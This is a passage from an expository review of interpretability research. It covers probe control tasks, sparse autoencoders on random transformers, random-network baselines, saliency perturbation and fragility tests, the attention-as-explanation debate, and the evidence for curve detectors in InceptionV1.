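Control tasks can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe predicts parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, and earlier researchers had concluded that the first layer represents them better. But the second layer has higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, and that the probe relies on this.

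They also ran an untrained network on top of ELMo's learned word vectors. A linear probe reached 96.3% on it, almost as much as on ELMo's second layer, with a selectivity of 20.6. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This may be true of the word vectors here, but selectivity was fairly high even though the layers above them had learned nothing. A careful study needs both kinds of control because they test different things.

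Other NLP researchers accepted the need for controls but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control looks nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model simply memorises each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure also reflects how hard the labels are to learn, and researchers don't have to tune the probe's size to make it selective.

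*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found conflicting evidence about the selectivity of its method, which gets a language model to output the part of speech itself, without a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared. The paper's other evidence suggested it was the most selective. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption behind control tasks that activations cannot contain information about random labels, so any success must come from the probe. But activations do contain each word's identity, which is all the control task requires.

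Despite these disputes, researchers still use randomised controls, which they fit to the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a preprint, trains probes on the internal states of language models as they reason step by step. The probes predict whether copying a state into another run will let the model recover the answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes scored higher than this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

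### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by how well it reconstructs activations and by whether its features have clear descriptions. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether a network needs to have learned anything to do well on these measures. They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

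- the normal trained model;
- the model with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same average size and spread;
- the same, but with the learned word vectors left in place;
- the model as it was before training began;
- the trained model with fresh noise in place of each word's vector every time the word appears.

The last version was the negative control, so its scores should be close to chance. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote a description of each feature from text that activated it, then tried to use that description to pick out the examples in which the marked words were the ones that activated the feature.

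For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the negative control stayed near chance. Heap and colleagues report these results mostly as curves, so no single pair of numbers summarises the comparison. The overlap was weaker in small models, where the random versions scored relatively low. This agrees with an earlier finding by Trenton Bricken and colleagues that such scores separate trained one-layer networks from random ones.

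Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network can have describable features because text itself is sparse, in that most concepts come up rarely, and random layers may preserve or even amplify this sparsity. They leave the question open, but the negative control offers a clue. In a random network, "the" still has the same vector every time it occurs, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to it. The control rules out such a feature by changing the vector at each occurrence.

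Heap and colleagues also calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words, and the results support this reading. In the trained model, the spread grew from layer to layer, as it should if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it stayed low, and features responded to one word or a few. An SAE feature for "the" can get an excellent score because it is easy to describe.

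The paper's title is therefore broader than its conclusion. Heap and colleagues write that some features in trained models clearly come from learned computation. They object that the averages can't show whether a particular SAE has found any such features. They also allow that an SAE on a random network may be faithful to the little that the network does. If so, the mistake is to read a high score as evidence that the network has learned something.

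### Dead salmon and random BERTs

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to track the task, because it tested a great many points without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis, run on a system known to lack the mechanism, still returns an explanation.

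Their demonstration uses BERT with random weights. They fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. For every layer, they extracted the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and correlated each with whether the review was positive or negative. Several correlations were significant at p < 0.05. They also trained a simple probe, which predicted the sentiment better than chance. These results would ordinarily count as evidence that a network represents sentiment, but this network had not been trained.

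The correlations are easier to explain than the probe's success. If a researcher tests 100 components that have nothing to do with sentiment, about five will correlate with it at p < 0.05 by chance. Méloux and colleagues deliberately left out the usual correction for multiple comparisons and do not expect the correlations to survive it. The probe's success need not be luck. A random network scrambles its input but doesn't erase it, so a review containing "awful" still produces different activations from one containing "wonderful". The probe can learn that difference from its training labels.

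Guessing is therefore the wrong standard of comparison. Méloux and colleagues propose a test against many random networks. Run the method on the real network and record how well its explanation fits, T. For a probe, T could be its accuracy. Then build B random versions of the network, run the whole analysis again on each, and count how many do at least as well as the real one. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with a score of at least T) / (B + 1).

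The 1s added to the numerator and denominator count the real network as one of the draws, so p can't be zero. Its smallest possible value is 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of random networks. A test can therefore reach the customary threshold of 0.05 with as few as 19 random networks. With 20, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 100 it is 1/101, or 0.0099. If three of 20 random networks match the real one, p is 4/21, or 0.19, which is too high to support a claim.

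Méloux and colleagues applied the test, with 100 random networks, to three kinds of probe:

- **Sentiment.** On 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin. No layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, though the later layers were moving in that direction. At the 5% level, this means that at least five of the 100 random networks did as well.
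- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers beat the random networks. Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding that the other layers lack grammatical information. Much of it is already present in the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers.
- **Geography.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. Here the random versions kept the learned word vectors, which on their own accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers improved on it slightly, and by the last layers the difference from the random versions was clear.

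The geography result depends on what Méloux and colleagues chose to randomise. They left the word vectors in place, so the test measures whether the later layers add anything to them. If they had randomised the vectors too, it would have measured whether the model as a whole had learned any geography, and a trained model would have passed far more easily. They list other options, such as randomising one block or using a partly trained network, and recommend that researchers report their choice.

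Méloux and colleagues overstate the case when they write that with fully random weights "no dead salmon artifacts can remain". By their own guarantee, a test at the 5% level can still give a false positive up to one time in 20, and a researcher who tests many layers still needs to correct for multiple comparisons. They also call the removal of such artifacts "a low bar". A probe that beat all 100 random networks would show that training had made sentiment easier to read from BERT's activations, but not that BERT uses it.

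## Perturbation tests and the attention debate, 2015 to 2021

A saliency method can pass the tests with random weights and still mark the wrong pixels. The deletion test checks the marked pixels by removing them. If a map ranks a dog's ears highest, the classifier's score for "dog" should fall quickly without them. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced the test in 2015 for black-and-white images, and Wojciech Samek and colleagues extended it to colour.

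Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give the usual score, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Let f₀ be the classifier's output for the intact image and f_k its output after k deletions, starting with the highest-ranked pixel. For L deletions,

AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) · Σ (f₀ − f_k), with k running from 1 to L,

averaged over all images. If the output starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the score is (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.7)/4 = 0.35. If it falls only to 0.85, 0.8 and 0.75, the score is 0.075, and the map has done worse. Researchers can also delete the lowest-ranked pixels first, in which case a good map should get a low score.

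The main objection, which Binder and colleagues conceded about occlusion, is that the output may fall because a photograph full of holes is unlike the images the network was trained on, and not because the ears are gone. Sara Hooker and colleagues (2019) responded by deleting the top-ranked pixels from the training images, training a new network of the same design on the damaged images and measuring how much accuracy it loses. This network has been trained on images with holes, but it may rely on different features from the original. If the original relied on the ears and the new one learns to use the snout, the new network's accuracy holds up and a correct map gets a bad score. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, and it can only rate a method as a whole, not a single map.

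### Changes that leave the prediction intact

Another way to test a map is to change the image without changing the prediction. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, started with a small network that reads MNIST digits, with black pixels as 0 and white pixels as 1. They then made a copy of the network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black was −1 and white was 0. To cancel out a shift m, they adjusted the bias b, the constant that each first-layer neuron adds to its weighted sum:

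wᵀ(x + m) + (b − wᵀm) = wᵀx + b.

The two networks therefore have identical activations, predictions and gradients, and Kindermans and colleagues argue that their saliency maps should be identical too. The gradient and guided backpropagation maps were identical, but the gradient × input maps differed because that method multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, and the white strokes of the digit now had the value 0. Integrated gradients produced identical maps with a black reference image but not with an all-zero one.

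A black reference image did not protect integrated gradients against other shifts in the input. Kindermans and colleagues calculated a shift from a hand-drawn cat and kept it faint enough for the digit to stay visible. The maps from gradient × input, layer-wise relevance propagation and both versions of integrated gradients then showed a cat as the explanation for a digit. Only PatternAttribution, which derives its reference point from variation in the data, was unaffected.

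Guided backpropagation passed this test, although it had done worst with random weights. Its maps depend on the network's weights, which the shift doesn't change, so passing is weak evidence that the maps are right. The failures don't necessarily show that the other methods are unreliable. Gradient × input measures each pixel's contribution relative to zero, which represents black in one network and white in the other, so its two maps differ. Readers need to know this reference point to interpret either map.

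Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, left the network alone and searched for a tiny change δ to the image that would

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i and the same predicted label.

Here I is the saliency map and D measures how much it changes, for example by the importance lost by the pixels that originally ranked highest. Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks worked on the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method related to layer-wise relevance propagation. The altered photograph looked the same to a person and kept its label, but its map could highlight a different part of the picture. One version of the attack moved the highlights towards a region chosen in advance. Ghorbani and colleagues worried about a doctor using such a map to decide where to take a biopsy.

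They explain the fragility by the shape of the function that a deep network computes. The function is roughly linear within each of many small regions, and a tiny step across a border can change the gradient's direction. If so, the new map may be accurate, because the network's local behaviour has changed. Lipton had made much the same complaint about saliency maps in 2016. The attacks are a good reason not to choose a biopsy site from a gradient map, but they don't show whether the method or the network is at fault.

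### Scores that disagree

Tomsett and colleagues examined the deletion scores themselves. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and used four methods to make saliency maps for 10,000 test images: the gradient, gradient × input, deep Taylor decomposition and SHAP, which divides the network's output among the pixels by a rule from game theory. They also included an edge detector, which should score badly.

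"Deleting" a pixel in a colour photograph means changing its colour. When Tomsett and colleagues used the average colour of the dataset, gradient × input scored best, and when they used random colours, SHAP did. When they deleted the lowest-ranked pixels first, the ranking of methods reversed, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scoring best and gradient × input worst. An edge detector ranks flat areas such as sky lowest, and painting over the sky has little effect on the classifier. Painting over an edge in the average colour doesn't remove it, because a line of different contrast remains.

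They also tried a score that changes one pixel at a time and correlates the drop in output with the importance the map gave to that pixel. Its inventors called it "faithfulness", though it is only one way to measure faithfulness. Its correlation with the score for deleting pixels from highest-ranked to lowest ranged from 0.00 for SHAP maps to 0.34 for gradient maps. Its correlation with the score for deleting them in the opposite order, for which lower is better, was slightly negative for every method.

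The ranking of methods also changed from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 if every image produces the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value here was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. Earlier papers had reported only averages over all images, which hid the variation.

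Some of that variation may be real, since one method could explain frogs well and another ships. But a score that rewards the edge detector can't be measuring faithfulness to the network. Tomsett and colleagues studied one network on one task, and they claim only that such scores can be unreliable. They advise researchers to use several scores and look for ways to game each one. Scores for circuits later proved similarly sensitive to how researchers remove components.

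### Is attention an explanation?

NLP researchers had a candidate explanation that seemed to come free with the model. Many of their models read a text word by word and produced a list of numbers hₜ, called a hidden state, for each word. An attention module gave each hidden state a weight αₜ, with the weights adding up to 1, and the model made its prediction from the weighted sum

h = Σ αₜhₜ.

Researchers coloured words by their attention weights and presented the coloured text as the reason for a model's prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) acknowledged that one of them had done this himself. They tested the practice with two experiments on tasks that included judging film reviews, reading hospital notes and answering questions.

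The first experiment compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in output when the word is left out. Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. For recurrent networks, whose hidden states carry information from the surrounding words, the average agreement with the gradient ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 depending on the dataset and class. For a simpler model that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. The difference may arise because a recurrent network's hidden state at "waste" can contain information about the whole sentence, so a high weight there need not mean that the word itself mattered.

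In the second experiment, they kept the trained model fixed and changed only the attention weights. First they shuffled the weights 100 times per text. Then they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. One negative film review contained the phrase "what a waste of time", and the model had put much of its attention on "waste". The search found weights that favoured "was" instead and left the output at 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 positive. Shuffling the weights for the same review typically changed the output by only 0.006.

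Similar results were common but not universal. When the model correctly found signs of diabetes in a patient's notes, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words were enough to identify the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention weights do not provide meaningful explanations. They also conceded that the gradient is not a ground truth, that a prediction may have several good explanations, and that the attention module might never produce the weights they had found.

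Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first experiment convincing but not the second. The attention module computes its weights and learns together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had instead chosen new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Alternative weights are also easy to find, because an average review in the film dataset has 179 words and word-like units, and there are many ways to combine 179 numbers into one score. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore described attention as *an* explanation, not *the* explanation.

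They proposed four tests of their own. One replaces the learned attention weights with equal weights. On two news datasets, this only slightly lowered F1 (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1), from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped both datasets because

 attention can't be tested as an explanation on a task where the model performs about as well without learning it. On the diabetes notes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

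Another test was to train the same model eight times from different random starting points and measure how much the attention weights varied. The weights varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less surprising. They stayed much the same for short sentences from film reviews.

To correct the flaw in the earlier search, Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained a complete adversarial model. It had to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible:

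loss = (difference in predictions) − λ · (difference in attention weights),

where λ sets how much the second aim counts. This worked on all four remaining datasets. The adversary for the longer film reviews scored 0.906, against 0.902 for the original model, with clearly different weights. So Jain and Wallace were right that such alternatives exist, although their method had exaggerated how different the weights could be.

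In the remaining test, a simple network processes each word in isolation, then combines the words using weights taken from elsewhere. Weights that mark informative words should improve the network's performance. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
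| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights helped on every dataset. The adversary's weights were worse than equal weights on both film datasets, but did as well as the original's on anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the anaemia result to a skewed dataset in which the answer depends on a few words.

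These results show that attention had learned something about which words matter for the task, but not that the original model relied on those words. A list of strongly emotional words would probably also help the simple network with film reviews, though it wouldn't explain the original model.

### What counts as an explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter recognised that the dispute depended on the meaning of "explanation". Some researchers use the word for a plausible account of a decision, much as people justify their actions afterwards without knowing what went on in their brains. Under that definition, a second set of weights is no objection to the first, and attention should be evaluated by asking people, which Jain and Wallace had not done. But Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for the prediction. The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles do, because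 Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternative weights matter for this question, and that their own adversaries are a reason for caution when looking for the one faithful account.

In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg tried to settle the terms of the debate. They pointed out that the two sides had also tested faithfulness under different assumptions. Jain and Wallace mostly assumed that similar decisions should have similar explanations, while Wiegreffe and Pinter mostly assumed that models with the same predictions reach them by the same process. Jacovi and Goldberg also rejected the idea that attention deserves special treatment because it is part of the model. They argued that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as any other explanation.

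They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that a method could, for example, be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions. This fits the attention results well, because Wiegreffe and Pinter had already found large differences between datasets. Two measures from 2019 also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when the top-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency measures how well the model performs with only those words. But both tests delete words, and a review reduced to five words is an unusual input, just like a photograph with parts removed.

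### A call for falsifiable claims

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos argued that researchers studying saliency maps and those studying single neurons had made the same mistake of building intuitions from striking examples without checking them. Saliency maps were especially persuasive because gradient methods emphasise edges, which people naturally notice. But in one user study, the maps did not help people predict how a system would answer questions about images, and in another they helped only a little.

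Leavitt and Morcos borrow an example about neurons from Ferenc Huszár. A neuron might respond to static, images in which every pixel is random, yet a program that generates the neuron's ideal input may produce a plain grey square. Even when a neuron is described correctly, it may not matter much to the model. Researchers had found a "sentiment neuron" in a language model, but after others removed it, the model could still detect sentiment almost as well.

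Removing a neuron is also an imperfect test, because the rest of the network learned to work with that neuron in place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained image classifiers with a penalty on neurons that respond much more to some classes than to others. The networks largely did without such neurons, and some performed better. But another group found that in language models, removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones.

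They mainly asked for hypotheses that could turn out to be false. They start from the claim that feature-selective neurons are "the foundation" of how networks function, which no experiment could refute, and improve it step by step. In the final version, they predict that removing neurons selective for curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. They also include a rival hypothesis that the network represents curves across many neurons, in which case removing the corresponding direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

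Leavitt and Morcos also asked researchers to measure effects instead of inspecting pictures, to compare examples with a baseline such as an edge detector, and to run controlled studies with people when a method is meant to inform people. Viewers should be more suspicious of a picture the more intuitive it feels. Leavitt and Morcos did not present this advice as new, and it is mostly ordinary scientific practice. It does not solve the problem Tomsett and colleagues had found, because the fall in accuracy still depends on what the researcher uses to replace whatever was removed.

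### Agreement and disagreement by 2021

By 2021, both sides of the attention debate accepted that weights are not a faithful explanation just because they are easy to read, but they had not agreed on a test for faithfulness. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several attempts to make attention more faithful, such as forcing most weights to zero or taking the size of the hidden states into account. It also cites Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova, who asked in 2020 why researchers cared whether attention was faithful when saliency methods already existed. Saliency methods had a poor record of their own, so switching to them would not have helped much.

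The argument continued after transformers, the design behind current language models, replaced recurrent networks. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides had relied mainly on experiments. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal case against attention is mistaken, and that the part of the attention weights that affects the output can explain predictions in context-dependent tasks.

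Researchers also did not agree on how to score explanations in general. In the position paper *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, a preprint, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) still find no standard, reliable metrics. They warn that researchers can make a method look better by adjusting the evaluation settings, and that regulators will struggle to enforce the EU AI Act's transparency rules without better measures. They want future metrics to rely partly on human judgement, which Jacovi and Goldberg had ruled out for evaluating faithfulness five years earlier.

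## Converging lines of evidence in the Distill circuits work

The OpenAI researchers who wrote the circuits articles in *Distill* wanted to determine what individual neurons do. No benchmark existed for this, and a score averaged over thousands of images, which can rank saliency methods, can't show what a single neuron does. The researchers picked a few neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1, described what each one seemed to do, and then looked for ways the description could be wrong. In *Thread*, Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) set the series up as a living document that could gain authors as it grew.

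*Zoom In* opened the series with three claims:

- **Features.** Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions in a layer's activations, often to single neurons, and people can study and understand them.
- **Circuits.** Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
- **Universality.** Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

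Olah and colleagues called these claims speculative and modelled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann's first two claims, that the cell is the unit of living things and that it is both a separate entity and a building block, were right, but his third, that cells form the way crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it useful to state a strong claim even if it might turn out to be wrong, like Schwann's third.

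Universality had the least support. The Distill researchers had seen curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet as well as in InceptionV1, but described this evidence as anecdotal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) has since reported a similar circuit in a vision transformer, a very different architecture. Colour-contrast features combine into a line detector, line detectors into a curve detector, and line and curve detectors into a more complex curve detector, much as in InceptionV1. This adds one more example of a simple visual feature, but universality is a claim about features and circuits in general.

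The comparison with biology also gave the group a standard of evidence. Olah and colleagues noted that machine learning researchers tended to want a benchmark for interpretability methods, while researchers in human–computer interaction wanted user studies. The group proposed studying a network as biologists study an organism, by making falsifiable claims about it. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Such claims are testable because they are small, but they cover only a tiny part of what the network does.

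Olah and colleagues responded to critics who found this work too qualitative by pointing out that Robert Hooke's drawings of cells were also qualitative, yet changed biology. The example shows that qualitative results can matter, but not how to tell which ones are right.

### The case for curve detectors

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), the group's most thorough study, examines ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. The group chose these neurons partly for convenience. Almost everyone accepts that networks have edge detectors, and curves are a modest step beyond edges. Artificial curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons are close enough to the input for a researcher to trace every connection back to the pixels.

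"Curve Detectors" splits the statement that a neuron detects curves into four claims. The first is that the neuron responds to curves themselves rather than to something that often accompanies them. The second is that it responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. The third is that it has no important second function, and the fourth is that the ten curve neurons together cover every orientation.

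*Zoom In* lists seven arguments for these claims. The first is feature visualisation, which starts from an arbitrary image x and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation a(x):

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x, where η sets the size of each step.

For the curve neurons, feature visualisation produced curves every time, even when the researchers added a term that rewards variety. This is good evidence that neuron 3b:379 responds to curves rather than clocks, even though many of the photographs that activate it most show clocks. Everything in a visualisation is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the curves can't be incidental. But the procedure finds only what activates a neuron most strongly, so it might never reveal that a curve neuron also responds weakly to something quite different.

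The second argument, from dataset examples, covers those weaker responses. The researchers sampled photographs from the whole range of 3b:379's activations. The neuron fires (has an activation above zero) in only 11% of cases. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the visualisation, and weaker positive ones came from curves that were too flat or at slightly the wrong angle. Activations around zero came mostly from straight lines or images with no arcs at all. The most negative values, measured before the rectifier sets them to zero, came from curves turned more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation. A curve detector would be expected to show this gradual decline, which a list of the top ten images couldn't have shown.

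Nick Cammarata then labelled more than 800 of these images by hand, without seeing the activations, as curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves or unrelated images. The labels separated well by activation, but many images that excited the neuron were labelled as neither curves nor imperfect curves. Strong activations are also so rare that the neuron fired weakly or not at all on most of the images he labelled as curves. The researchers attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of curves. For that reason, *Curve Detectors* gives no precision–recall curve, and so has no reliable figure for how many curves the neuron misses.

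They measured each kind of image by its contribution to the neuron's average output instead:

E[a] = Σ a · P(a), summed over the possible activations a.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 for nine images in a hundred, 200 for one image, and zero for the rest. The one strong response contributes 69% of the total activation (200 of 290), although it is only one of the ten times the neuron fires. Measured by share of total activation, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379.

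The other 45% came from images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves for this neuron. The researchers attributed these to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. To check, they multiplied each earlier neuron's activation by its weight into 3b:379 and visualised the products. Many of the resulting pictures showed faint curves that Cammarata had missed, perhaps because hours of looking at curves had given him afterimages. The researchers concluded that in such cases the neuron was a "superhuman curve detector". That may be true, but the labels were supposed to be an outside check on the neuron, and the researchers used a visualisation of the same network to settle disagreements in the neuron's favour. It would have been better to have a second person label the same images.

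Synthetic images avoid the labelling problem because the researcher knows exactly what is in them. Simple drawn curves produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average on photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The drawings contain no clocks or fur, so neither can explain the response.

The neuron also responds a little to straight edges, so the researchers used drawings of angles to test whether any shape in the right orientation might excite it. The neuron responded when one side of the angle lined up with its preferred curve, more when both sides did, and more still as the researchers rounded off the corner. They couldn't test every possible shape, so some other stimulus could still excite it. Barely perceptible changes in the orientation or curvature of the drawings also moved the activation by several standard deviations,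 a sensitivity that the label "curve detector" leaves out.

For the joint tuning argument, the researchers took photographs that excite one curve neuron and rotated them. Its response faded, and the neuron for the next orientation began to fire. This would not have happened if the ten neurons had been detecting ten different objects that happen to contain curves. The test can't show that the shared feature is a curve, because a family of angle detectors would behave the same way. In this test, the ten neurons together covered every orientation, as the fourth claim requires. Their responses to drawn curves fit that claim less well, with two large gaps among the orientations and some smaller ones. The researchers explained the gaps partly by "double curve" neurons, which respond to two different orientations.

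### Reading and rebuilding the circuit

The remaining three arguments rely on the weights. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so a small grid of weights, here 5 × 5, connects an earlier neuron to a later one. Each weight gives the earlier neuron's effect at one position. Between an early curve detector and a later one with the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, so the later neuron fires when small pieces of curve line up along that path. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path and suppress the later neuron. The pattern of weights rotates with the later neuron's preferred orientation.

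This explains how the neuron comes to respond to curves, which a list of images that excite it does not. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the weights that anything else makes the neuron fire, but they admitted that they didn't understand many of the smaller weights, which can have a large effect together. Their 5 × 5 grids also merge two steps of the network into one, ignoring a rectifier between them.

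Reading the weights also depends on knowing what the earlier neurons do. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compared an unexplained network to a program whose variables have no definitions. His group often used a neuron's visualisation as its variable name. If they misnamed a neuron in one layer, they would misread the weights in the next.

They also looked at how later neurons use the curve detectors. Neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use them in the expected way, so the response to curves is unlikely to be a by-product that the network doesn't use. This doesn't show how much the final classification depends on the curve detectors. Olah reported a more direct test of a different circuit. After his group removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

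For the last argument, Olah wrote a replacement for the curve circuit by hand. His small Python program set the weights of a new network, with hundreds of neurons over five layers leading up to curve detectors. It follows the algorithm that the researchers had inferred from InceptionV1, in which simple edge filters feed line detectors, and lines and early curves combine into full curves. The circuit has around 50,000 weights, but a short program can describe it because much of it consists of rotated copies of the same pattern.

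Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, compared the two networks on drawn curves and found that the artificial neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations, but perform less well with varied colours and textures. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, places this work in a tradition from the philosophy of science in which researchers take a mechanism apart, assign a function to each part, and may then rebuild it as a model.

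A vague or badly incomplete account of the algorithm would not have produced a working detector, and few other kinds of evidence in interpretability are as demanding. But a replacement can match the original's responses while computing them differently. The program's poorer handling of colour and texture suggests that InceptionV1's neurons do more than it captures, possibly through the small weights that nobody had explained. Olah, who built the detector, was also the first to work out how the curve neurons are made from lines and edges. If someone else had built the detector from his written description, the result would also have tested whether the description was clear and complete without his private knowledge.

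### Whether the arguments are independent

*Curve Detectors* justifies the whole approach by arguing that the researchers are unlikely to have missed something big if every perspective gives the same picture. A little probability shows when this works. Let pᵢ be the chance that a wrong description survives test i. If the tests fail independently, the chance that it survives all n of them is

p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ.

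If four independent tests each miss a wrong description one time in five, the chance that all four miss it is 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. But if there is also a one-in-ten chance of a flaw that defeats all four tests, the chance that a wrong description survives is at least 0.1, and adding more tests with the same flaw won't bring it below that.

The seven arguments for curve detectors are only partly independent. The first is feature visualisation itself, and several of the others rely on it. Cammarata defined the labels by similarity to the neuron's visualisation. The pictures that explained away the unlabelled 45% were also visualisations, and many of the names that the researchers used when reading the weights came from visualisations. The tests with synthetic curves and rotated photographs depend much less on feature visualisation. If it turned out to be unreliable, the case for curve detectors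 would probably survive, but with fewer arguments behind it.

All seven arguments also start from a neuron that someone has already picked out, so they can't be used to find a feature that has no neuron of its own. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, which look for directions across many neurons, to the same layers. Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve neurons, while others responded to curves at orientations that no neuron had covered. The original descriptions of the ten neurons may have been correct, but the family also included curve features without neurons of their own.

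The choice of neurons also limits the result. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) acknowledges that curve detectors are unsurprising in a vision model, since biologists had already found them in the visual cortex of animals. The article studies neurons that Olah and colleagues had not guessed existed. These neurons respond when one side of their field of view contains fine detail and the other is smooth, which seems to help the network find the boundary of an object against a blurred background. The researchers believed that all seven techniques worked on them with some adjustment. This is better evidence for the approach than another familiar feature would have been, though these neurons are also in the early layers, where synthetic images are easy to make.

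The arguments become harder to apply further into the network. One neuron in Olah's talk, 4b:409, appears to detect dog heads, but it might detect only snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads. A visualisation containing eyes, snout and fur in roughly the right arrangement counts against both alternatives. But drawing a dog's head from every angle requires a 3D model, whereas a line of code is enough to draw a curve. The boundaries between concepts can also be a matter of judgement. A neuron in layer mixed4a looked like a curve detector with some odd secondary responses until the researchers went through its dataset examples, which showed the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. They decided to call it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions.

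Polysemantic neurons are harder still. InceptionV1 has one neuron that seems to detect only cars, by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Arguments that a neuron has only one function don't apply to these neurons, but researchers can still describe each function separately. Olah and colleagues did this for the cat-and-car neuron, and others revisited their description in 2026.

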